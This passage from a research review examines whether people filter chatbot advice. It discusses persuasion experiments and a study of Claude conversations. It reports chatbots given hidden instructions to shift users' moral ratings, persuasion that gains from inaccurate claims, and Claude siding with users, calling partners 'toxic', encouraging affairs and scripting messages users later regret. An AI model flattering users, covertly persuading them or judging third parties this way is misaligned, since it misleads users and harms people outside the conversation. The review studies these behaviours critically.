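Studies that tracked behavior more closely have found less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with money at stake after talking to an AI, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. If some advisers argued for giving more and others for giving less, the averages could hide real changes of mind. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025), 81 people logged their meals every day for seven weeks. Adding counseling from a language model to a simpler diet chatbot had little or no effect on what they ate. That trial was small and its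 model is now old, so it is only a minor reason to doubt that people act on chatbot advice. Still, both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that three-quarters of people do what a chatbot tells them.

### Why high uptake does not mean that the filter failed

Even if everyone in the trial reported accurately, following advice is a failure of judgment only if the advice is bad, and the researchers tried to prevent bad advice. With clinicians, career coaches and relationship counselors, they developed a scale of harm from 0 to 4, based on departures from best practice and the potential for psychological or physical harm. They then trained a small language model on more than 6,000 examples that experts had graded on this scale. During the trial, this model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o wrote a new one whenever it flagged a reply as harmful.

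The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09 percent of all GPT-4o's replies to be potentially harmful. Without the checker, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

People who accepted all sound advice and rejected all harmful advice would have reported high uptake in this trial, and so would people who did whatever GPT-4o suggested. The trial could barely distinguish these two groups, because they would behave differently only when the advice was harmful, and the checker had removed almost all harmful advice.

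The advice may have been worse than the 0.09 percent suggests. The researchers reviewed only flagged replies, so the figure leaves out any harmful ones that the checker missed. The experts' agreement on how harmful an example was also ranged only from slight to fair. Harmless advice is not necessarily useful, either. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a personal problem were no better off, on a broad measure of well-being, than people who had chatted about hobbies. Those who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who had not, but this was just as true in the control group.

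The trial gives some hints about how people chose which advice to follow. People who found the advice surprising were more likely to say they had followed it. We would expect the opposite if people mainly tested advice against their existing beliefs, though the advice may have surprised them because they hadn't thought of it. Ratings of the advice's safety and value did not predict uptake once the researchers controlled for whether people had intended to follow it. This is weak evidence of carelessness, since people may have considered safety and value when they formed that intention.

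### Serious problems and consequential advice

Luettgau and colleagues scored the severity of each problem by combining the participant's own rating with one from GPT-4o. Participants were most likely to report following advice on problems of intermediate severity and least likely on very severe ones, though even then 62 percent said they had followed it. The drop may be because people are more cautious when more depends on the advice, or because severe problems are harder to do anything about in three weeks.

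The researchers measured the stakes of the advice separately, since a serious problem can call for a small step. They had GPT-4o rate the main recommendation in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo, and how long it would take to carry out. Uptake did not reliably depend on the stakes. The best estimate was a slight decline as the stakes rose, but the 95 percent interval only just included no change. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, and that developers should therefore build in safeguards instead of counting on users' discretion.

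Uptake barely fell as the stakes rose, which suggests that people did not become generally warier. Consequential steps take more effort and courage, and a cautious person might well postpone them beyond a three-week follow-up, so uptake should have fallen noticeably even if all the advice was good. People may still have scrutinized the advice, since someone who checks a sound recommendation carefully will usually accept it. But if GPT-4o had recommended a disastrous career move, a general reluctance to act on a chatbot's word in important matters would probably not have protected users. They would have had to recognize that this particular advice was bad.

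This inference is limited because the researchers could not ethically assign people to serious problems or risky advice, so they had to compare people who differed in other ways. A user who has already decided to resign may steer the conversation until the chatbot recommends it, and then report having followed high-stakes advice. Very risky advice was also rare, and the researchers left the highest-stakes category out of their chart because it had only seven participants.

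An experiment that uses questions with right answers can vary the stakes at random and include wrong advice. In the fourth study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 876 people answered such questions with or without wrong AI advice on the screen, and some had more at stake in being accurate. The advice lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points when the stakes were low and by about 13 when they were higher, so people with more at stake resisted the errors somewhat better. But the advice also reduced people's willingness to say "I don't know" by about 33 points whatever the stakes, even though withholding judgment is often the sensible response to advice one can't check.

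### Personalization and repeated use

The British researchers varied three instructions, but only personalization reliably affected reported uptake of the advice, which rose from 73.6 to 77.7 percent when GPT-4o had the participant's personal details. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in ordinary use, because a commercial chatbot may have information from dozens or hundreds of earlier conversations.

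*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), complicates this. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. After the first day's conversation, people with a personalized chatbot were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to act on its advice than people with an ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But one of the two personalized versions relied on earlier conversations, and there were none yet, so its effect may have come from the way its instructions made it talk.

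People became more inclined to act on the advice as the days went by, whether or not the chatbot was personalized. They also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, though they did not rate its responses as more appropriate. In the British trial, too, experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice. If familiarity has this effect in general, studies based on a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot will underestimate how readily regular users follow their own chatbot's advice.

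Participants with the ordinary chatbot, and those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, also ended the five days less comfortable seeking advice from friends, acquaintances or experts, who might have offered a second opinion.

Akbulut and colleagues did find one sign of selective rejection. In a final task, participants could accept an AI's suggestions for new uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Participants whose chatbot remembered them accepted somewhat more of the plausible suggestions than those with the ordinary chatbot, but no more of the impossible ones. However, impossible uses are much easier to spot than bad advice about a marriage.

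### Practical advice with a moral side

The British trial was about practical problems, some of which were also moral. The relationship questions were about whether any of the participants' relationships felt like a burden, and whether they had done things to hurt others that they might regret. It is hard to advise someone about either without taking a view on what they owe another person.

Nobody scored whether GPT-4o's advice was morally right. The harm scale covered safety and professional standards, so advice could pass the check and still be unfair to someone outside the conversation. For example, a man who finds his father a burden might get safe advice to visit less often, with no mention of how much the father depends on him. GPT-4o was also one of the models that sided with users in quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' tests. It therefore probably made more moral errors than safety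 errors in the trial, and participants may have acted on some of those moral errors without anyone recording it.

Flattery may have encouraged people to follow the advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to report following it when GPT-4o had flattered them more. But the overall sycophancy score showed no reliable link, and people who invite compliments may also be more inclined to tell a researcher that they followed the advice.

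The 75.6 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for moral advice in general, because practical advice mostly serves the goals of the person who asks for it, whereas moral advice sometimes requires a sacrifice for someone else's sake. A person who adopts a new bedtime may still refuse to apologize to a sister. People could therefore follow demanding moral advice at a rate well below the trial's figure. They may more easily follow advice that excuses them, since it requires no sacrifice.

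### How many people ask

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31 percent used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. A quarter used them for deep conversations, but the survey's examples of these included politics and music as well as religion and morality, so there is no separate figure for moral advice.

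The respondents came from an online panel, and 93 percent of them had tried a chatbot, compared with 58 percent of UK adults in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Ipsos put weekly use at 35 percent. If 31 percent of those weekly users also seek personal support from chatbots, that group would be about 11 percent of UK adults.

Only 38 percent of people trusted chatbots at least somewhat about personal relationships, compared with 67 percent about health, while 90 percent trusted friends and family about relationships. Yet in the British trial, people who discussed relationships reported following the advice almost as often as people who discussed health (70.5 and 73.0 percent). This may be because those who distrusted chatbots on relationships could have picked another topic. Both rates are below the overall 75.6 percent, so the researchers must have calculated them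 on a different basis.

In ordinary life, many people may use chatbots even if they distrust them and could ask someone else. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source that is always available and that they trust well enough over one they trust more but find harder to reach.

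## Persuasion experiments on moral and political views

The British trial provided little evidence about bad advice because its checker removed nearly all of it. Persuasion experiments are better suited to the question because researchers tell a chatbot which view to promote, whether or not it is right, and measure how far people move toward that view.

### Five minutes of talk about a wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes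 and then rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

For four of the events, the chatbot discussed the event with participants and had hidden instructions to change their rating. If a participant had rated the event above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure of the situation. If the rating was below 5, it emphasized foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. For the other four events, which served as controls, participants chatted about harmless topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

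| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed toward strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed toward leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control events (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

If the chatbot had aimed to move people to the end of the scale, its immediate pass-through would be 0.22 for strictness and 0.08 for leniency. But it was told that the change did not have to be drastic, so a more forceful chatbot might have moved people further.

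Opinions about punishment changed less. Overall, they shifted modestly in the chatbot's direction right after the conversation, but the effect was gone two weeks later. Arguments for leniency did not reliably reduce the punishment people wanted at any point, and arguments for strictness increased it only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues note that they instructed the chatbot to change immorality ratings, not punishment. If people change their opinion of a wrong without changing what they want done about it, some of a model's errors may never affect how they act.

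Participants found the persuading chatbot and the small-talk chatbot about equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that participants did not notice the influence. This inference is weak because the researchers did not ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds, and people can notice such an attempt without objecting to it.

### Ratings that drift toward the middle

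The study's main weakness is that the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway because of regression to the mean. Someone who gives the manager an 8 may be in a severe mood that day and would give a more typical 6 on another. In a pilot study, other people gave each of the eight events an average rating between 4.5 and 5, so ratings as extreme as 7.48 and 3.19 were likely to move back toward the middle. The control events in the table can't rule this out, because their average combines high and low ratings and would hardly change if the high ones fell and the low ones rose.

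In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues tested whether regression to the mean could explain the changes in ratings. They separated the control events that people had first rated above 5 from those rated below 5, and compared each set with the events on which the chatbot had pushed in the matching direction. Right after the conversation, only the ratings that the chatbot had tried to change had moved. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the evidence is much weaker for leniency (p = 0.045) than for strictness (p = 0.008).

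The analysis of the following two weeks is less reassuring. The high control ratings fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but if people's other high ratings were falling without any persuasion, the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. The abstract nevertheless reports that the effect grew stronger. The researchers compared the first ratings with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third, which would have shown how much of the chatbot's effect was left.

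Time spent thinking about the events might also explain the immediate effect, because it could moderate a hasty rating whatever the chatbot says. Participants spent five minutes discussing the events that the chatbot argued about and did not discuss the control events. The study could have tested this explanation with a chatbot that discussed the events without taking a side.

The chatbot never tried to make a harsh judgment harsher, so the study doesn't show whether it could have. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested this in an experiment with 1,968 people and GPT-4, and found what its title states. If the same is true of morality, chatbots are better at making people doubt their convictions than at making those convictions more extreme. That could still weaken the human filter, since people use their convictions to reject bad moral advice.

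The study also can't show whether people rejected wrong arguments more often than right ones. Two participants could hear opposite arguments about the same manager, and on average people moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. But if the right rating was near the middle, the chatbot was moving people on both sides closer to it.

### Arguments on 707 political issues

Much larger experiments on political views avoid most of these problems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had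 no persuasive conversation, so any regression to the mean should have affected both groups.

Conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. Among unmodified commercial models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive, at 11.8 points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and extra training raised agreement by 15.9 points.

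These are points on the scale, not percentages of people who changed sides. An average shift of 9.4 could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. The effect was larger among people who initially disagreed with the stance, averaging 15.2 points overall and 26.5 for the most persuasive combinations. Someone who disagrees starts in the lower half of the scale and could move up by 50 to 100 points. Dividing the shifts by that possible movement gives a pass-through of 0.15 to 0.30 on average, and 0.27 to 0.53 for the most persuasive combinations. The average is roughly in line with the estimates for chatbots that took sides in a quarrel. Most of the change that the models argued for did not happen.

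GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive when people talked with it than when they read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. Experiments that show people a fixed piece of advice may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot can persuade them.

In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read GPT-4o's advice on six everyday dilemmas. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice, but this low opinion may not have protected them from its influence. In the second experiment, people's judgments changed by an average of 22 points after selfish advice and 15 after altruistic advice. People who started closer to the altruistic answer would have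 had more room to move toward the selfish one, so the larger change doesn't prove that they resisted selfish advice less.

In the political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made a model persuasive. Telling it to provide facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

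### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and skilled humans in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

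The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned for a second round after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers, who ask members of the public for support or donations. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

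| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion contest | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 12.9 points |

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The AI's lead also held for all ten issues and nearly every group of participants examined. The lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among people who knew less), so knowledge gave some protection. But most kinds of people still moved in the same direction, whereas those who argue that human judgment filters AI advice expect people with different backgrounds to judge the same advice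 differently.

The trolley experiments used identical advice for ChatGPT and the moral advisor, so they could not measure any advantage a machine has in composing its own arguments. In these conversations, that advantage was mainly volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. People therefore resisted these chatbots too little by the standard of a human adviser, at least when the length of the chatbot's replies was not limited.

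In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more. Part of the difference came from more people donating, but donors also gave more after talking to Claude.

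In the study by Maier and colleagues, by contrast, talking to an AI made no difference to average donations. The results may differ because Claude was explicitly trying to raise money in this experiment and had instructions to describe what a donation would achieve. The experiment is better evidence about behavior than a rating scale, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy. It also shows that people can be moved to do good, which doesn't establish that they would do wrong as readily.

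### Whether listeners notice false claims

In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to emphasize information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower.

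Less accurate models persuaded listeners more, but they also made more claims, so listeners may still have been screening for accuracy. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, which leaves about 4.7 accurate ones. With the most persuasive combinations, a conversation contained 22.1 claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, which leaves about 15.5. A listener who spotted and ignored every false claim would therefore have heard over three times as many accurate claims from the less accurate models, and might well have been more persuaded.

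Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that falsehood was a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. When they told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. But if people filter out false claims, lying should make a model less persuasive, and the test could easily have missed that effect because accuracy fell so little.

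The experiments with debaters and canvassers provide more direct evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. People were hardly more likely to think a partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly assign true and false claims, so something else about the conversations could have hidden a difference in their effects. Still, it is hard to see how people could have selectively rejected false claims without reporting more suspicion of partners who made many of them.

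Participants in a ten-minute chat about policy had little chance or reason to check a statistic. People who ask for moral advice are often in the same position. For example, whether a woman should report a colleague may depend on what usually happens to people who do, and a chatbot could easily get that wrong. Other errors in moral advice, such as giving too little weight to a promise, are not factual, so these experiments don't show whether people notice them.

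### From a few points to many people

An average shift of several points doesn't show how many people switched sides, since most could have kept their view. In the experiments on UK policy, 48 percent of those who had opposed the stance supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's estimated lead was 16.5 percentage points. If a million people rightly opposed something and each talked to such an AI, it would win over about 165,000 more of them than human persuaders would.

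Much of the influence wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their own participants again, typically ten months after a conversation about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading limits the spread of a model's errors, but it presumably also removes the benefits of good advice, and it comes too late for anyone who has already acted. Several months after the donation experiment, Claude had no detectable effect on a new donation decision, but people had already made their first donations.

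Researchers paid the participants in these experiments, and the conversations on policy typically lasted 14 minutes. Campaigners may struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot for that long. This obstacle protects people from political persuasion more than from bad moral advice, because someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel has started the conversation and wants an answer.

Attitudes toward politicians may also be harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. Many people are similarly committed to a view on abortion or euthanasia, but probably not to a view on whether to cancel plans with a friend.

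### Influence without instructions to persuade

In all of these experiments, someone told the AI which view to promote, but the argument from scale is mainly about a model that gives wrong advice when nobody intends it to. The experiments show how far an AI can move people's views when told to persuade them. An ordinary chatbot doesn't usually assemble dozens of claims for one side, and it often leans toward what the user already thinks, as Conlon and Schwardmann found. Its effect in a single conversation is therefore probably smaller.

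Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbot summaries written in response to simple questions about historical events can influence readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happens even when the information is accurate. If so, checking the facts would not protect readers, because a summary can influence them through what it emphasizes and leaves out.

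*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of framing alone. In the study, 336 people decided whether to change US defense spending while talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The value-framed chatbots changed people's budget choices compared with the neutral one, without open partisanship or misinformation. The framing was deliberate, but a model could pick up a similar slant from its training. Moral advice is especially open to this, since describing a choice as a matter of loyalty instead of honesty can strongly influence the decision.

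A small unintended influence could have a larger total effect than deliberate persuasion, because it needs no campaign and can affect every conversation on the subject. Rival campaigns can also use equally persuasive chatbots to argue for opposite sides, so their effects partly cancel out, whereas a slant in a model's weights pushes all of its users the same way.

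## How users treat moral advice in real Claude conversations

In the studies described so far, researchers recruited nearly all the participants and usually chose the topics. Records of ordinary use show people who took their own problems to a chatbot because they wanted an answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that the chatbot might be leading people away from an accurate view of the world, from their own values, or from acting on those values.

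### What counts as handing over a moral judgment

*Value judgment distortion potential* arises when a user delegates moral judgments to the AI, so that its values could replace the user's own. Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for distortion because a transcript seldom shows a user's actual values. They did not assess whether the advice was right. A user who relied on Claude for every moral decision would count even if all its answers were excellent, but one who kept arguing with terrible advice would not.

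Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as pure coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then used written criteria to rate the remaining 110,233 conversations on a four-level scale. The ratings took into account how often the user sought a verdict, how much was at stake and how confident the AI sounded. For each level, the table gives an example from the criteria and the frequency reported in Anthropic's summary of the study.

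| Level | Example | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | A user wonders whether to leave a partner who doesn't share their hobbies, and the AI asks what feels true to them about the relationship | About 98% |
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to ghost someone after three dates, and the AI says it was disrespectful and immature | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | A user wants to study art but their parents want engineering, and the AI says the parents are right | 1 in 210 |
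| Severe | A user asks more than 40 times whether the AI thinks they are a good person | 1 in 2,100 |

(The 98 percent is what the other three levels leave over, including everything that Haiku discarded.)

To test the ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on this scale and six related ones. Opus gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. This agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are too few to validate the count of severe cases, which were rare. The full sample contained only about 700. If Opus had wrongly rated one in 200 of the conversations it read as severe, about 550 of those 700 would be false alarms. Haiku also missed some cases. In a separate test, it discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

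### From rare cases to daily counts

Sharma and colleagues used the same method to measure reality distortion potential, which covers cases such as an AI confirming a user's delusion, and action distortion potential, which covers users leaving value-laden decisions or acts to the AI. For each kind, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases.

These averages are low partly because so many people use Claude for programming. About 40 percent of the conversations involved software development, where under 1 percent showed moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, and roughly 5 percent for health and for society and culture.

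The paper applies such rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. Severe reality distortion potential occurred in 0.076 percent of the sample, which would be 76,000 conversations a day. For severe cases involving value judgments, the paper's range gives between 10,000 and 100,000 a day, and Anthropic's more exact rate of 1 in 2,100 gives about 48,000. Opus rated 7,883 conversations in the sample, or 0.53 percent, as moderate or severe for value judgments, which would be about 526,000 a day.

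These figures count conversations rather than people, so someone who consults a chatbot about everything may be counted several times a day. The calculation also assumes that another chatbot's users would behave like Claude's. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ between companies, and a chatbot used less for programming might well have a higher rate.

These conversations don't all involve bad advice, either. If the model gave wrong advice in 5 percent of the 526,000, the same error rate as in the invented example of the million people, about 26,000 conversations a day would include both a wrong answer and a user inclined to accept it.

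Someone who trusts human judgment can point out that over 99 percent of conversations fell below the moderate level for value judgments. Even in conversations about relationships, more than 90 percent showed no moderate or severe potential of any kind. At the mild level, the user may ask for Claude's opinion but keeps the main authority over the decision. On this evidence, systematic moral dependence on a chatbot is unusual.

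But low dependence doesn't show that people filter out wrong advice. The user who asks once about ghosting, accepts the verdict and acts on it would still get a mild rating. Participants in the trolley experiments read a single piece of advice, and it changed many of their judgments without systematic dependence. The levels measure how far people hand over their moral judgment, not how much the advice changes it, so dependence can be low while pass-through is high.

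The criteria also leave out much of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied. If a user thinks badly of her sister and Claude merely agrees, Opus should not count this as value judgment distortion, because the user had already made the judgment herself. Opus should count it only if Claude goes further and confidently makes its own moral judgments about the sister. The 98 percent will therefore include many conversations in which Claude wrongly sided with the user.

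### What users did with the verdicts

No researcher read the conversations in the main sample. Opus summarized the relevant behavior in each one, software grouped similar summaries into clusters, and a model described each cluster with illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

The most common pattern in the 7,883 conversations was Claude judging the character of someone in the user's life. In one cluster about romantic relationships, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. The users asked questions such as "did I handle it correctly", often dozens of times, and some ended relationships based on the answers. In another cluster, Claude told users who were having affairs that their spouses were "emotionally dead" and that the affair meant "choosing authenticity", and it did not raise the betrayed spouse's point of view. Users in a cluster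 about family disputes told Claude they trusted it, in one case because it was "better at the moral math".

Sharma and colleagues report that users in these conversations almost always asked for the verdicts and rarely pushed back. Most kept returning for reassurance about the same situation rather than moving on to ever larger questions. Anthropic concludes in its summary that these people voluntarily gave up their own judgment and that Claude went along with it rather than imposing its own.

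Pushback is rare partly because of how the researchers selected the conversations. They told Opus to treat repeated pushback as a sign of healthy use, so conversations in which users argued with Claude were less likely to be among the 7,883 selected. We therefore can't infer that Claude's users in general seldom dispute its moral advice. The estimates are also coarse because Opus coded 141 cluster descriptions instead of the individual conversations. One phrase about users accepting verdicts could stand for about 56 conversations on average. Sharma and colleagues add that the descriptions were not always faithful to the transcripts.

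The study establishes fairly well that some people use almost no filter. The experiments on pass-through mostly reported averages, which can hide such a group. If the people who defer most also ask most often, an average across recruited participants will understate how much of a model's moral advice gets through.

### Scripted messages and regret

Users also asked Claude to write messages for them. Opus found moderate or severe action distortion potential in 13,172 conversations, most often because Claude wrote complete scripts. In one cluster, Claude wrote messages to romantic interests, including the emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before replying. Users sent these messages with little or no change and came back for the next one. They pushed back somewhat more often than users who asked for moral verdicts, but acceptance was still far more common.

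A message that ends a relationship or confronts a parent implies a view of what the sender owes the other person. A user who asks for a script may check only whether it sounds right, without considering whether to be harsh, as they could have if they had asked about that directly. If the script is needlessly cruel, sending it is itself wrong.

Opus found signs of action distortion that had actually happened in 0.018 percent of all conversations, or about 270. In a cluster of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. They then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users did judge the advice for themselves, but only after sending the messages.

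The 270 conversations don't show how often people regret following Claude, because a case counted only if the user expressed regret or something close to it. This excluded people who were glad they had sent the message and people who regretted it but never told Claude. The definition of distorted beliefs was broader and did not require regret. Opus found that users had apparently adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and most of those users went on believing it.

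### Why no distorted value judgment turned up

Sharma and colleagues detected no case in the main sample in which Claude had actually distorted a user's values, but their method could hardly have found one. A case counted only if the user adopted a moral view because of Claude and later disowned it for that reason, all within the same conversation.

Suppose Claude tells the woman who asks whether to break with her brother that he is toxic and that she owes him nothing. If she comes to believe this, she has nothing to complain about, and the transcript ends with her thanking Claude. If she realizes two years later that this was never really her own view, she is unlikely to return to the old conversation to say so. Even if she expressed her regret in a new conversation, the researchers would have missed it, because they looked at each conversation in isolation.

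Krügel and colleagues gave opposite advice to comparable groups, so they could detect influence that people had not noticed. A single transcript has no comparison group, so the main evidence of influence is the user's own account. People who have absorbed someone else's judgment may sincerely misidentify where it came from.

The researchers also had no confirmed case on which to test the classifier, so nobody knows whether it would have recognized one. They acknowledge that detecting no cases is not evidence that none occurred.

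### Approval ratings and a rise over time

Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. About 80 percent had a thumbs up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the share was above average among conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Training models on such ratings may therefore reward the behavior that creates this potential, as with the flattery discussed earlier.

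Approval fell well below average when a conversation contained signs that Claude had actually distorted the user's actions or value judgments. (Opus evidently flagged a few cases of distorted value judgments in this sample, though none in the main one.) The drop follows largely from how these cases are defined, since people who say they regret taking advice will tend to rate it badly. Still, the ratings suggest that users seldom recognize a problem before it has harmed them.

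High approval doesn't necessarily mean people enjoy being misled. The paper describes an invented user who is overwhelmed with work, hasn't eaten by one o'clock and begs the AI to decide what to do next. One answer firmly tells the user to stop and eat. Most people in that state would be grateful for it, but it counts as supporting disempowerment under the researchers' criteria.

That example comes from a test of a preference model, the kind companies use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They then generated up to 32 answers to each and picked the one the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers changed little, so training on those scores would probably not make the problem much worse, but it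 wouldn't fix it either.

Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. A growing share of the conversations dealt with personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, or better models may have given programmers less to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which of these mattered most.

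### Research by the model's developer

Sharma, who led the study and did the analysis, and McCain both worked at Anthropic. Their two coauthors, who supervised the project, came from outside the company. An Anthropic model also rated people's conversations with Anthropic's models. The company has an obvious interest in low rates and in an explanation that stresses what users do. However, *Who's in Charge?* reports findings that reflect badly on Claude, such as its encouragement of affairs, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting.

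Sharma and colleagues published their criteria, so other companies could apply them to their own chatbots. Outsiders can't check the original ratings, because the conversations are private. Anthropic has given teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to clustered data for their own research. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed or redacted 1.8 to 3.3 percent of the clusters, and its staff made the final decisions about what to share.

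## Advice and delegation in die-rolling experiments

Die-rolling experiments can show what people would have done without an AI, which the Claude conversations can't, but only for one small temptation. Researchers have used them to study both AI advice and *delegation*, which means giving an AI a task with instructions or a goal and letting it choose how to act.

Participants roll a die, report the result, and are paid more for reporting a higher number. If they roll in private, nobody can tell whether any one person lied. But honest reports should average 3.5, and about one in six should be a six. If a large group's reports average well above 3.5, some members must have lied. Researchers can instead show each roll on a computer screen, which lets them detect every lie but tends to make people more honest.

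### Advice to lie and advice to tell the truth

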